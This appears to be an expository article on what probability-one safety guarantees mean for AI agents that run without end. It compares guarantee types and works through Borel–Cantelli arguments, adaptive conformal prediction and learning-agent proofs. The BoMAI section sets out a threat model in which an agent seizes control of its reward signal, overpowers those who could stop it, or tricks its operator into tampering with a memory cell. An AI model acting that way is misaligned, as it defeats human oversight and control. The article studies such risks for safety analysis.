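# What a probability-one guarantee means for an agent that acts indefinitely

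## Five things a safety guarantee can say

An AI agent is a computer system that acts on its surroundings, for example by sending messages, editing files, moving money or steering a machine. A safety guarantee for such an agent is a mathematical statement about how often, if ever, it will do something its designers have ruled out. The agent's behaviour and its surroundings are partly random, so these statements use probability, and the strongest-sounding ones hold "with probability one". Depending on what exactly is guaranteed, an agent with a probability-one guarantee may never break a rule or may break rules for years. If the agent has no planned end, these differences determine whether it will almost certainly fail.

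Suppose an agent sorts email, updates customer records and pays invoices for a company. Its work is divided into *episodes*, which are bounded pieces of work, such as tasks or sessions, that follow one after another. It completes 1,000 episodes a day, or 365,000 a year, and reaches a million in under two years and nine months. It has no planned end date, so the mathematics treats its run as an endless sequence of episodes. No real machine runs forever, but a guarantee for an endless run also covers any finite one.

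*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that researchers usually train and test agents in episodes of finite length, whereas an agent at work often has to act over an endless sequence of steps. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial, error and reward, an episode often ends with a reset to a fresh start. The office agent gets no reset, so a file it deletes in one episode is still missing in the next.

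### Trajectories and violations

A *trajectory* is the complete history of what the agent does, from its first episode onwards. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) defines it for a system whose next state depends on its present state and a random disturbance. The starting state and an endless sequence of disturbances together determine the whole trajectory. For the office agent, the disturbances include the requests that arrive, the replies that other programs return, and the random draws by which a language model picks its next word. For a given starting state, a probability over sequences of disturbances therefore determines a probability over trajectories.

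Here, an event is a set of possible outcomes, as Velleman (2009) explains on the website AskPhilosophers using the example of endless coin flips. The event "the agent deletes a customer record at some point" is the set of all trajectories in which it does so, and its probability is the total weight of that set.

A *violation* is an event that the safety requirement forbids, anything from a repairable rule breach to an irreversible catastrophe. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts both prohibited actions and unacceptable resulting states. In its leading example, a user asks an agent to clean an inbox but get approval before deleting any email. Many harmless exchanges later, the user asks it to resume cleaning, and the agent starts deleting emails without asking. This is a violation even if the inbox ends up clean, because the user never withdrew the rule.

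*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) defines safety requirements so that every trajectory that breaks one has a finite "bad prefix", an opening stretch that no later behaviour can put right. Every violation therefore occurs at a definite time, in a numbered episode. Let $V_k = 1$ if episode $k$ contains at least one violation and $V_k = 0$ otherwise.

### What "almost surely" means

If you flip a fair coin forever, the probability that the first $n$ flips all land heads is $2^{-n}$, which is about one in a thousand for ten flips and less than one in $10^{30}$ for a hundred. The probability that every flip lands heads is at most $2^{-n}$ for every $n$, so it is zero. Yet the all-heads sequence is as possible as any other single sequence. Each has probability zero, and one of them will occur.

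The opposite event, that at least one tail appears, has probability one. Mathematicians say that it happens *almost surely*, meaning that any exceptions have a total probability of zero. The same is true of a biased coin as long as tails has some fixed positive probability on each flip. If the flipping stops after a million flips, all heads has a tiny but positive probability, so a tail is no longer almost sure.

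Philosophers have argued over whether a possible event should ever get probability zero. Timothy Williamson held that an infinite run of heads must get probability zero even if one admits infinitesimals, numbers above zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. Howson (2019) rejects his argument in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*. Standard safety proofs use ordinary real numbers, so this dispute doesn't affect them. Exceptions with probability zero are also no practical worry. It matters far more whether the event with probability one is "no violation ever" or "no violation after some point".

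AI papers sometimes use "almost surely" more loosely than mathematicians do. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) uses it to mean "with a probability approaching one" and applies it to single responses. The paper's method reached measured safety rates of 91.04% on one language model and 100% on another. At the lower rate, an agent that gave 1,000 responses a day to similar prompts would give about 90 unsafe ones. The phrase "not safe with probability one" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the agent will almost surely do harm or only that its probability of staying safe is less than one.

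### The five guarantees in words and symbols

Below, $P$ is the probability over trajectories. Under a *never-violate guarantee*, with probability one, no violation ever occurs:

$$P(V_k = 0 \text{ for every } k) = 1.$$

An *eventual guarantee* is weaker. With probability one, violations stop after some finite time:

$$P(\text{there is a } K \text{ such that } V_k = 0 \text{ for every } k > K) = 1.$$

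Almost every trajectory has a last bad episode $K$, but no single $K$ need work for all of them. Nobody need know $K$ in advance, and the guarantee sets no upper limit on it, so the agent may commit many violations before it stops. A single violation would disprove a claim that the agent never violates, but no finite record can disprove this guarantee, because the violations could still stop after a million bad episodes.

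A *long-run average guarantee* concerns the fraction of episodes that contain a violation. With probability one, that fraction tends to zero:

$$P\left(\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} V_k = 0\right) = 1.$$

A variant requires only that the fraction not exceed a stated level in the long run, say one episode in 10,000, rather than tend to zero. Violations can continue forever even if the fraction tends to zero. Suppose that the office agent commits a violation in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers. It commits 1,000 violations in its first million episodes, or 0.1%, and the percentage keeps falling, but the violations never stop. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, make a similar point about the size of violations, which can shrink to zero almost surely even if the violations do not all cease after a finite time.

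With a *per-episode bound*, the probability of a violation in any one episode has an upper limit $\varepsilon$:

$$P(V_k = 1) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } k.$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this as one of seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Under this "joint chance constraint", the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during a fixed-length episode must stay below a threshold. Guarantees for agents built on language models often cover less than an episode. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, found that the most mature way to enforce safety is runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, and that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches.

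Finally, a *lifetime bound* puts an upper limit $\delta$ on the probability that even one violation ever occurs:

$$P(V_k = 1 \text{ for some } k) \le \delta.$$

Wu and colleagues seek a bound of this form, requiring a system to stay inside its safe set at all future times with at least a stated probability. Goodall and Belardinelli impose one on a learning agent, which must maximize its reward while keeping its probability of ever violating the safety constraint below the limit.

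A bound of one in a thousand is much weaker when it applies to each episode than when it applies to an agent's whole lifetime. The per-episode bound allows the office agent an average of one bad episode a day. Under the lifetime bound, if a company ran 1,000 such agents forever, on average at most one would ever commit a violation.

A sixth kind of statement, very common in safe reinforcement learning, limits the expected total cost of violations. Goodall and Belardinelli object that a limit on an average does not guarantee that unsafe events never occur. Such a limit can still give a lifetime bound if every violation counts in full, because the chance of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number. But the usual formulation discounts later violations. With a discount factor of 0.999 per episode, a violation ten days into the office agent's life counts about 1/22,000 as much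 as one at the start, so the limit hardly constrains what happens after the second week.

### Which guarantee implies which

Reinforcement learning theorists have studied how guarantees about learning relate to one another. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) showed, for instance, that an algorithm with small regret (its total shortfall against the best possible policy) may still make the worst possible choice infinitely often. The table below shows how the five safety guarantees relate. In it, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are strictly between zero and one, and the long-run average guarantee is the version with a fraction of zero.

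| If this holds | Never-violate? | Eventual? | Long-run fraction zero? | Per-episode bound? | Lifetime bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-violate | – | yes | yes | yes, at zero | yes, at zero |
| Eventual | no | – | yes | no | no |
| Long-run average | no | no | – | no | no |
| Per-episode bound $\varepsilon$ | no | no | no | – | no useful one |
| Lifetime bound $\delta$ | no | only with probability at least $1-\delta$ | only with probability at least $1-\delta$ | yes, at $\delta$ | – |

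A limit on lifetime risk also limits the risk in each episode, because a violation in episode 500, for example, is also a violation during the agent's lifetime. A limit on each episode's risk does not cap lifetime risk in the same way, because small risks add up. With only a per-step limit, the limit on total risk grows in proportion to time, as *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for its own guarantee. At one in a million per episode, the office agent's total limit reaches 100% after 1,000 days and no longer rules anything out. The only exception is a per-episode risk of exactly zero, which keeps the total risk at zero even over infinitely many episodes.

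Neither an eventual guarantee nor a lifetime bound implies the other. An agent that violates in every episode of its first day and never again satisfies an eventual guarantee, but its probability of ever violating is one. Suppose instead that an agent has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it violate in every episode, and otherwise never violates. It has a lifetime bound of 1%, but it doesn't satisfy an eventual guarantee, because with probability 1% its violations never stop.

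That flawed agent also explains the least obvious "no" in the table. Its risk in each episode is 1%, but the long-run fraction of bad episodes is either zero or one. To limit that fraction, the bound has to hold in every episode *given everything that has happened so far*. Shen and colleagues use a conditional probability of this kind, which they call the *hazard*. It is the probability of a violation at the next opportunity, given the history and no violation yet.

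### Repairable and irreversible violations

None of the symbols above shows how bad a violation is. A misfiled email wastes a minute of someone's time, but if the agent wipes the only copy of an archive, nothing it does later can restore it. Shen and colleagues separate ordinary task failures, which a retry can often fix, from safety violations, which may make a retry impossible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including harms well short of a global disaster, such as a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle.

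Counting violations makes sense when they can be repaired. A company can put a price on ten misfiled emails a day and may be content if the fraction misfiled falls. For irreversible violations, the first one is what matters, and a falling average can mislead badly. An agent that is certain to wipe the archive satisfies both the eventual and the long-run average guarantee for that violation, because the archive can be wiped only once.

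Some standards of good learning have the same gap. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent makes a choice that can lead it into Hell. Hell is a *trap*, a state from which the agent cannot recover the value or safety it has lost. Every action there is equally bad, so a standard that compares the agent only with the best it could still do counts the agent as successful. Plaut and colleagues note that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful, often because actions have no lasting effects or because the agent is reset. They instead require the agent's total added chance of catastrophe, compared with that of a mentor it can consult, to go to zero, which is stricter than requiring the average per step to go to zero.

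### Chance in the world and ignorance about the agent

A probability of violation can have two sources. The world may be random, so that the same agent stays safe in one future and fails in another, or the people who run the agent may not know which agent they have. Wu and colleagues use a separate number for each. They know how their system responds to disturbances but not how likely each disturbance is, so they draw a finite sample and compute a certificate from it. One number is their confidence that this certificate is correct. The other is the probability, over all futures, that a system with a correct certificate stays safe forever. With both at 99%, at most 1% of samples would lead to a wrong certificate, and under a correct one at most 1% of futures would contain a violation.

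Merging the two numbers can make very different agents look alike. Suppose the company is 99% sure that its office agent is sound and never violates, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is faulty and has a one in 100 chance of a violation in each episode, independently. For the company, the probability of a violation in the next episode is then 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. That probability is the same for an agent known to have a one in 10,000 chance of a violation in every episode, again independently.

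Both agents have the same probability of a violation per episode, but the agent with the known chance will commit one every ten days on average, and will almost surely commit at least one. The agent of unknown quality has a 99% probability of never committing any, but if it is the faulty version, it will commit about ten a day. A week of records would give the company strong evidence of which version it has. The company already knows the other agent's chance of a violation, and could lower it only by changing the agent or its surroundings.

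## Why probability one can coexist with any number of violations

At 1,000 episodes a day, the office agent would need about 2,740 years to complete a billion episodes. If it committed a violation in every one of them and none afterwards, it would still satisfy both an eventual guarantee and a long-run average guarantee. Both guarantees concern limits, which no finite number of episodes can change.

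### Tail events

Probability theorists call an event a *tail event* if changing a finite number of episodes can never change whether it occurs. Suppose we record each of the agent's bad episodes as a one and each good episode as a zero, then overwrite the first billion entries with ones. If the violations eventually stopped before the edit, they still eventually stop after it. The long-run fraction of bad episodes doesn't change either, because the first billion entries make up a shrinking share of the record as it grows. "No violation ever occurs" is not a tail event, since changing a single entry can make it false.

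An eventual guarantee allows any agent with a retirement date to commit violations in every episode. If the company retires the office agent after ten years, that means all 3.65 million episodes. A clean record can't show whether the guarantee holds either, because endless violations could still follow a billion good episodes. To learn anything about later episodes from the record, the company needs an assumption that links them to earlier ones, for example that the risk stays constant.

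If the episodes are independent, every tail event has probability zero or one (Kolmogorov's zero–one law), so the agent can't have, say, a 70% chance of eventually stopping its violations. The agent with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw has a 99% chance of eventually stopping only because the flaw is common to all its episodes, which makes them dependent.

### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

The two Borel–Cantelli lemmas are the standard tools for determining whether violations stop. Let $p_k$ be the probability of a violation in episode $k$.

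By the first lemma, if the sum $p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + \dots$ is finite, then with probability one only finitely many violations occur. This holds however the episodes depend on one another.

The proof is short. The probability of at least one violation from episode $n$ onwards is at most $p_n + p_{n+1} + \dots$, and this remainder shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, because the whole sum is finite. If infinitely many violations occur, then at least one occurs from episode $n$ onwards, whatever $n$ is. So for every $n$,

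$$P(\text{infinitely many violations}) \le \sum_{k=n}^{\infty} p_k,$$

and a probability that is no larger than any of these remainders must be zero. Estrada and Högele (2022), in *Moment estimates in the first Borel-Cantelli Lemma*, point out that this familiar argument undersells the result. The sum of the $p_k$ is exactly the expected number of violations, so that number has a finite average as well as being finite.

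The second lemma is a partial converse. If the sum is infinite and the episodes are independent, then infinitely many violations occur with probability one. Because the episodes are independent, the probability of no violation from episode $n$ to episode $m$ is the product of the factors $1 - p_k$. This product is at most $e^{-(p_n + \dots + p_m)}$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows. So after any episode, another violation follows with probability one.

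Suppose the risk of a violation in episode $k$ is $1/k$, independently of all other episodes. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ is infinite, so the violations never stop, although they become very rare. On average, about 14 occur in the first million episodes and 21 in the first billion.

### One streak with a random end

The episodes can have the same risks without being independent. Before the agent starts, it draws a random number $N$, with $P(N \ge n) = 1/n$, and then commits a violation in each of the first $N$ episodes and none afterwards. The probability of a violation in episode $k$ is again $1/k$.

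This time the violations do stop with probability one, because the chance that $N$ exceeds every number is smaller than $1/n$ for every $n$. The second lemma doesn't apply, since a violation in episode 100 implies a violation in each of the 99 before it. The agent therefore has a true eventual guarantee. Yet its expected number of violations is

$$E[N] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} P(N \ge n) = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots = \infty.$$

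Half of such agents stop after a single violation. But among a million of them, on average one would violate in each of its first million episodes.

Waiting gives little reassurance that the violations will stop soon. Given that the agent has violated in all of its first $n$ episodes, the probability that it will also violate in all of the next $n$ is $\frac{1/(2n)}{1/n} = \frac12$. After a year of nothing but violations, there is an even chance of at least another year of them, and after ten such years, an even chance of at least ten more. Throughout, it remains true that the violations will stop with probability one.

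### Rare runs that keep growing

A long-run average guarantee also allows runs of violations that keep getting longer, even without randomness. Suppose the agent violates in episodes $2^k$ to $2^k + k - 1$, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$. The bad episodes are 2, then 4 and 5, then 8 to 10, then 16 to 19. Before episode $2^{20}$, which is a little over a million, there are $1 + 2 + \dots + 19 = 190$ of them, or about 0.018%. Before episode $2^{30}$, a little over a billion, there are 435, or about 0.00004%. As with violations at the square numbers, the fraction tends to zero although the violations never end.

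The runs here are short, at 20 episodes after the first million, but the fraction of bad episodes can tend to zero even when the runs grow much faster. If the run that starts at episode $2^k$ lasts for $2^k/k$ episodes, rounded down, the fraction still tends to zero, though slowly. The run that starts at episode $2^{20}$ then lasts for 52,428 episodes, which is 52 days of work for the office agent without one good episode.

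Bank supervisors have a similar problem. They check a bank's risk model by counting the days on which losses exceed a limit that the model predicts will rarely be crossed. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes that the traditional tests, including the Basel Committee's "traffic light" system, miss clustering because they use only the total count. Several bad days in a row can drain a bank's capital quickly, while the same number spread over a year may do little harm. Since work by Peter Christoffersen in 1998, statisticians have developed many tests that also check whether a loss was predictable from what came before. A company could test its agent's violations in the same way.

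### Runs under a constant risk

Violations can cluster by chance alone. Suppose each episode has the same positive risk $p$ of a violation, independently of the others, and divide the endless sequence into blocks of 50 episodes. Each block consists entirely of violations with probability $p^{50}$. This probability is tiny but positive and the same for every block, so its sum over all blocks is infinite. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, infinitely many blocks consist entirely of violations with probability one. The same argument works for any block length, so runs of every finite length occur with probability one.

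How long must one wait for them? Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi answered this in 1970. Their law, as *An Alternative Proof of an Erdős-Rényi Law* (2026) gives it for tosses of a biased coin, is that the longest run in $n$ episodes almost surely approaches

$$\log_{1/p} n = \frac{\log n}{\log(1/p)}$$

in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to one. For $p = 0.01$ and a billion episodes, the formula gives $9/2 = 4.5$, so the longest run should be about four or five. A simple count agrees. There are about a billion places where a run can start, and four given episodes in a row are all bad with probability $10^{-8}$, so about ten stretches of four should occur. For five in a row the expected number is 0.1, so such a run is possible but unlikely. Permitting a few good episodes inside the run makes no difference in the limit. *On dynamical bit sequences* (2007) gives the same law for runs with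 any fixed number of such defects, although over a realistic number of episodes these runs would be somewhat longer.

A run of ten violations is just as certain as a run of four, but at a 1% risk per episode it takes about $10^{20}$ episodes on average to appear, or more than 200 trillion years for the office agent. So an event with probability one, like an eventual guarantee, can be irrelevant in practice.

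The law also helps identify violations that share a cause. If an agent with a measured violation rate of 1% commits ten violations in a row within its first few years, they almost certainly share a cause, such as a corrupted file, a misread instruction or a change in the incoming requests, and any calculation that treats them as independent is wrong.

### A real guarantee of this kind: adaptive conformal prediction

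*Conformal prediction*, a widely used statistical method, has a guarantee with the same gap as these artificial constructions. It turns a model's single best guess into a set of plausible answers designed to contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For the office agent, the set might be a range of dates on which a customer will pay, and the prediction is a *miss* if the payment falls outside that range. The classical method assumes that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the same data points is equally likely. Customers who start paying later during a recession break that assumption.

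Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a correction that works without it. Their method, known as ACI, keeps a running number $\alpha_t$, which controls how large the next set is. A smaller $\alpha_t$ gives a larger set. After each outcome, the method updates it by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ is a small step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. A miss therefore makes the next set larger and a hit makes it slightly smaller.

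The guarantee follows from two simple facts. First, $\alpha_t$ can't wander far. Once it falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer, so the next prediction can't miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. Once it exceeds one, the set is empty, so the next prediction must miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Second, the total movement of $\alpha_t$ over $T$ steps is $\gamma$ times the gap between the expected and the actual number of misses. If the movement is limited, the gap is too. With probability one, for every $T$,

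$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès set $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.005$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, so the right-hand side is $181/T$. After a million predictions, the number of misses must be within 181 of 100,000, even if an adversary chooses the data. This is stronger than the long-run average guarantee alone, because it gives an explicit limit on the error at every moment.

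The guarantee still allows long runs of misses. Each hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045. If the first 1,800 predictions are all hits, $\alpha_t$ climbs from 0.1 to 1, and 223 misses in a row can follow before $\alpha_t$ drops below zero and forces a hit. A cycle of 2,007 hits followed by 223 misses can then repeat forever, with a miss rate of exactly 10%. If misses were independent at that rate, the longest run in 2,000 predictions would typically be about three.

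Gibbs and Candès tested the method on volatility forecasts for 12 stocks and measured the hit rate over a moving window of 500 trading days. For the four stocks they displayed, the hit rate stayed within the range that independent misses would produce. A version without the update did much worse, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The method's results are good evidence against bursts of hundreds of misses, but weaker evidence against short bursts, since a run of ten misses shifts a 500-day average by only about two percentage points.

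### The criticism of the long-run rate

A more basic objection is that a method can reach the right rate without predicting anything. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a way of "cheating" in which the method outputs the set of all possible answers in 90% of rounds and the empty set in the other 10%. The full set always contains the truth and the empty set never does, so the miss rate is 10% on any data. The paper's remedy is to require the right rate separately among rounds in which the method used similar thresholds, and within chosen groups of cases. The cheat fails this test because its empty sets miss every time.

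Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, accept that the objection applies to their own method, which may reach its target only because sets that are too large at some times cancel out sets that are too small at others. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, distinguish the gap between the average and the target from the average of the gaps in each round. The cheating method's average is exactly on target, so the first gap is zero. But its chance of a hit is 10 percentage points too high in nine rounds out of ten and 90 points too low in the tenth, so the average gap is 18 points.

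One response is to demand good performance over shorter periods. Gibbs and Candès (2022) run several copies of ACI with different step sizes and favour those that have done well recently, which limits the extra loss over every period of a chosen length. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives such a limit for periods of all lengths at once. This limit grows roughly with the square root of the period's length, so it constrains the loss usefully over thousands of predictions but very little over ten.

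Another response is to cap the number of misses at every moment. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies a rule under which the misses up to time $t$ may never exceed $\alpha t$. The reason for the rule is that correcting a miss takes resources, which may not yet be available when a miss occurs under a long-run guarantee. The cap prevents an early burst of misses but not a later one, because unused misses accumulate. After 1,800 hits, for example, a 10% cap permits 200 misses in a row.

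Tightening the long-run guarantee can make individual predictions worse. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, consider an ideal predictor that uses the true distribution and misses with probability exactly 10% each time. Over a million independent predictions, its count of misses has a standard deviation of 300, which is more than the deviation of 181 that ACI permits with the settings above. To stay within that narrower limit, ACI must repeatedly make its sets larger or smaller than the ideal ones. Gui and colleagues prove that this trade-off applies to any method. If the permitted deviation in the count grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, the constraint does not increase the order of the unavoidable learning error. If it grows more slowly, the chance of a miss at individual times must stray further from the target. A company that wants to limit the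 risk of each episode may therefore be worse off with a stricter limit on the average.

Safety engineers have begun to use ACI where misses could be dangerous. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines it with a safety filter, which overrides a controller's action if it looks unsafe, and relies on the same long-term error bound. On a vehicle, a few misses in a row at one bend could cause a crash, even if the yearly average is good.

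### What would close the gap

An eventual guarantee is far more useful with a bound on the time of the last violation. For each episode number $n$, such a bound limits the probability of any violation at or after episode $n$. For the agent with a single random streak, the bound is $1/n$, so the risk of any violation after the first day is below one in 1,000. If the company can run the agent for that first day on a copy of its records, where mistakes do no harm, it turns the eventual guarantee into a modest lifetime bound. Reducing the risk to one in a million would take a million trial episodes.

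The alternative is a bound on the number of violations. Dann and colleagues introduced a criterion of this type, called Uniform-PAC, for learning agents. With high probability, it limits the number of episodes in which the agent falls short of the best policy by more than a given amount, for all such amounts at once. But such a bound doesn't determine when the mistakes happen, and the last may come very late.

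The difference can be extreme. Suppose that the risk in episode $k$ is $1/k^2$, independently of the other episodes. The expected number of violations is $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The probability of no violation from episode $n$ onwards is

$$\prod_{k=n}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k^2}\right) = \frac{n-1}{n},$$

so the probability of at least one is $1/n$. That is exactly the figure for the agent with the single streak, whose expected number of violations is infinite. The two agents stop at equally unpredictable times, but one does far more damage along the way. If violations are repairable, the company should care mostly about that damage. If a single late violation could be ruinous, the small expected number is little comfort.

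Dependence between episodes also affects the chance of many violations. If an agent has a 10% chance of committing ten violations and otherwise commits none, its expected number of violations is one. If the episodes are independent and the expected number is still one, the probability of ten or more violations is below one in a million, by a bound due to David Freedman that Estrada and Högele reprove.

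To bound the expected time of the last violation, we need risks that fall faster. A lemma in *Deviation frequencies of Brownian path property approximations* (2023) implies that the expected index of the last bad episode is at most $p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + \dots$, even if the episodes are not independent. This sum is infinite for risks of $1/k^2$, but for risks of $1/k^3$ it is again about 1.64.

*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) is about a *time-uniform* guarantee, one that holds at all times at once with a stated probability. The goal is to control the miss rates of all prediction sets together, whenever the user stops, instead of only their long-run average.

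Sometimes no usable bound on the stopping time exists. *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024) shows that, for the general classes of random process it studies, no computer program can always calculate how fast a process settles down, even when the process settles with probability one. Such a program would solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. A weaker "metastable" rate is still computable in these cases, and it limits the wait for a calm stretch of any chosen length. The company could use this rate to work out by when a quiet month is likely to begin, but not whether the violations would resume after it.

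## Learning agents whose safety proofs concern the long run

A learning agent starts out ignorant, so it is easier to prove what it will do after enough experience than what it will do at first. Many proofs about learning agents therefore give eventual guarantees, usually without a bound on how long they take to hold. Some of the exceptions rely on a human adviser for safety, and others limit the number of mistakes or the risk of each decision.

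### BoMAI, an agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical agent meant to address a worry about agents that learn from reward. A capable enough agent could get more reward by seizing control of the reward signal than by doing its task, which would give it a reason to overpower anyone who might stop it.

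BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent chooses actions only to maximize reward within the current episode. Anything it causes outside the room happens too late to affect that reward, so it gains nothing by seeking power there.

However, the agent has to learn this fact. It plans with a *world-model*, a program that predicts observations and rewards, and in each episode it uses the most probable one. In one model, the reward may be what the operator gives, while in another it may be the number stored in a certain memory cell. As long as nobody has tampered with the cell, both models fit the data equally well. But an agent using the second model could expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting some process outside that alters the cell.

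A world-model is *benign* if the reward it predicts for an episode does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. To favour benign models, the design multiplies a model's initial probability by a number $\beta$, between zero and one, for every memory cell the model uses during an episode. The idea is that keeping track of the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory. The safety theorem is then

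$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{there is an } i_0 \text{ such that the model in use is benign in every episode } i > i_0) = 1.$$

The number $i_0$ is inside the probability, so, as in any eventual guarantee, it varies between trajectories and has no stated upper bound. Before $i_0$, the agent may plan with a model in which gaining outside power increases reward. The limit in $\beta$ is outside the probability, so for any particular $\beta$ the probability may be less than one. Anyone who built BoMAI would have to choose one $\beta$ and would get a guarantee slightly weaker than an eventual one.

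The proof treats all the models that use more memory than the true one as a single rival to it. The probability that this rival infinitely often predicts the data at least $c$ times as well as the true model is at most $1/c$. So if $\beta$ is small enough to give the true model more than 100 times the rival's initial weight, the chance that one of these larger-memory models is in use infinitely often is below 1%. Ville's inequality, a standard result about such ratios, gives the same 1% bound on the chance that one is *ever* in use. The delay is unknown because another step of the proof needs the model in use to be accurate about everything that will follow from the agent's behaviour. The model becomes that accurate with probability one, but nobody knows when this will happen.

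The theorem also assumes that, with probability one, every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true model. In support, the paper reports that among agents with above-median scores on OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This evidence is weak, because a trend allows exceptions, and a single compact model that is accurate but not benign would break the proof. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) keeps the form of the theorem but changes the measure of memory to count a program's internal states as well as its memory cells, since doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell.

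Two more assumptions are that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the true environment is among the agent's models. The second would require BoMAI to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives, so nobody can build it as described.

BoMAI also relies on a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn enough from watching. The long-run guarantee on the mentor's workload is that the squares of the takeover probabilities have a finite expected sum. But a takeover probability of $1/k$ in episode $k$ would satisfy this condition, and the takeovers might never stop, as with violations at that rate.

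### Cosmic rays and the agent's whole life

Even a better proof could not promise a risk of exactly zero in the episodes before $i_0$, because physical errors can corrupt an agent's observations. Suppose that designers have built an agent that correctly infers from its observations what people value. It must be able to learn almost any set of values, so some finite series of observations would convince it that people were better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and with a tiny but positive probability they flip exactly the bits that produce this series. A never-violate guarantee for this agent would therefore be false.

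The argument doesn't undermine an eventual guarantee in the same way, because the fraction of flipped bits settles at a very low level in the long run, and a competent learner can allow for that much noise.

Nor does it follow that an endless life will almost surely end in disaster. As the agent gathers evidence, it should take more and more false data to change its conclusions. Suppose that misleading it in episode $k$ takes $k$ particular bit flips, each with an independent probability of one in 1,000. The total risk over an endless life is then at most

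$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} + \frac{1}{1{,}000^2} + \frac{1}{1{,}000^3} + \dots \approx 0.1\%.$$

If three flips were always enough, the risk would stay at one in a billion per episode, and disaster would eventually happen with probability one, after a billion episodes on average. Cosmic rays rule out a lifetime risk of zero, but not a small bound on that risk. Whether such a bound holds depends on how quickly the agent becomes harder to mislead.

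### Traps and curiosity

Learning itself can be a much larger source of risk. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two actions. In one world, action A earns a reward of 1 every time, while taking action B even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other world, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out without risking that state. Whatever it does, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the worlds.

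Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined a less demanding standard called *asymptotic optimality*. Let $V^\pi(h_t)$ be the discounted reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect after the history $h_t$, and let $V^*(h_t)$ be the most that any policy could expect from there. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability one.}$$

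In the weak version, the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's own value only has to go to zero on average over time. Both values are calculated from the agent's present position, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal.

Even this standard is dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and its environment satisfies one assumption, then every event, with probability one, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is *accessible* if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$.

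If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses every opportunity to do so. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer reach any destructive state has lost most of its abilities. For the office agent, the event could be deleting the only copy of the company's archive.

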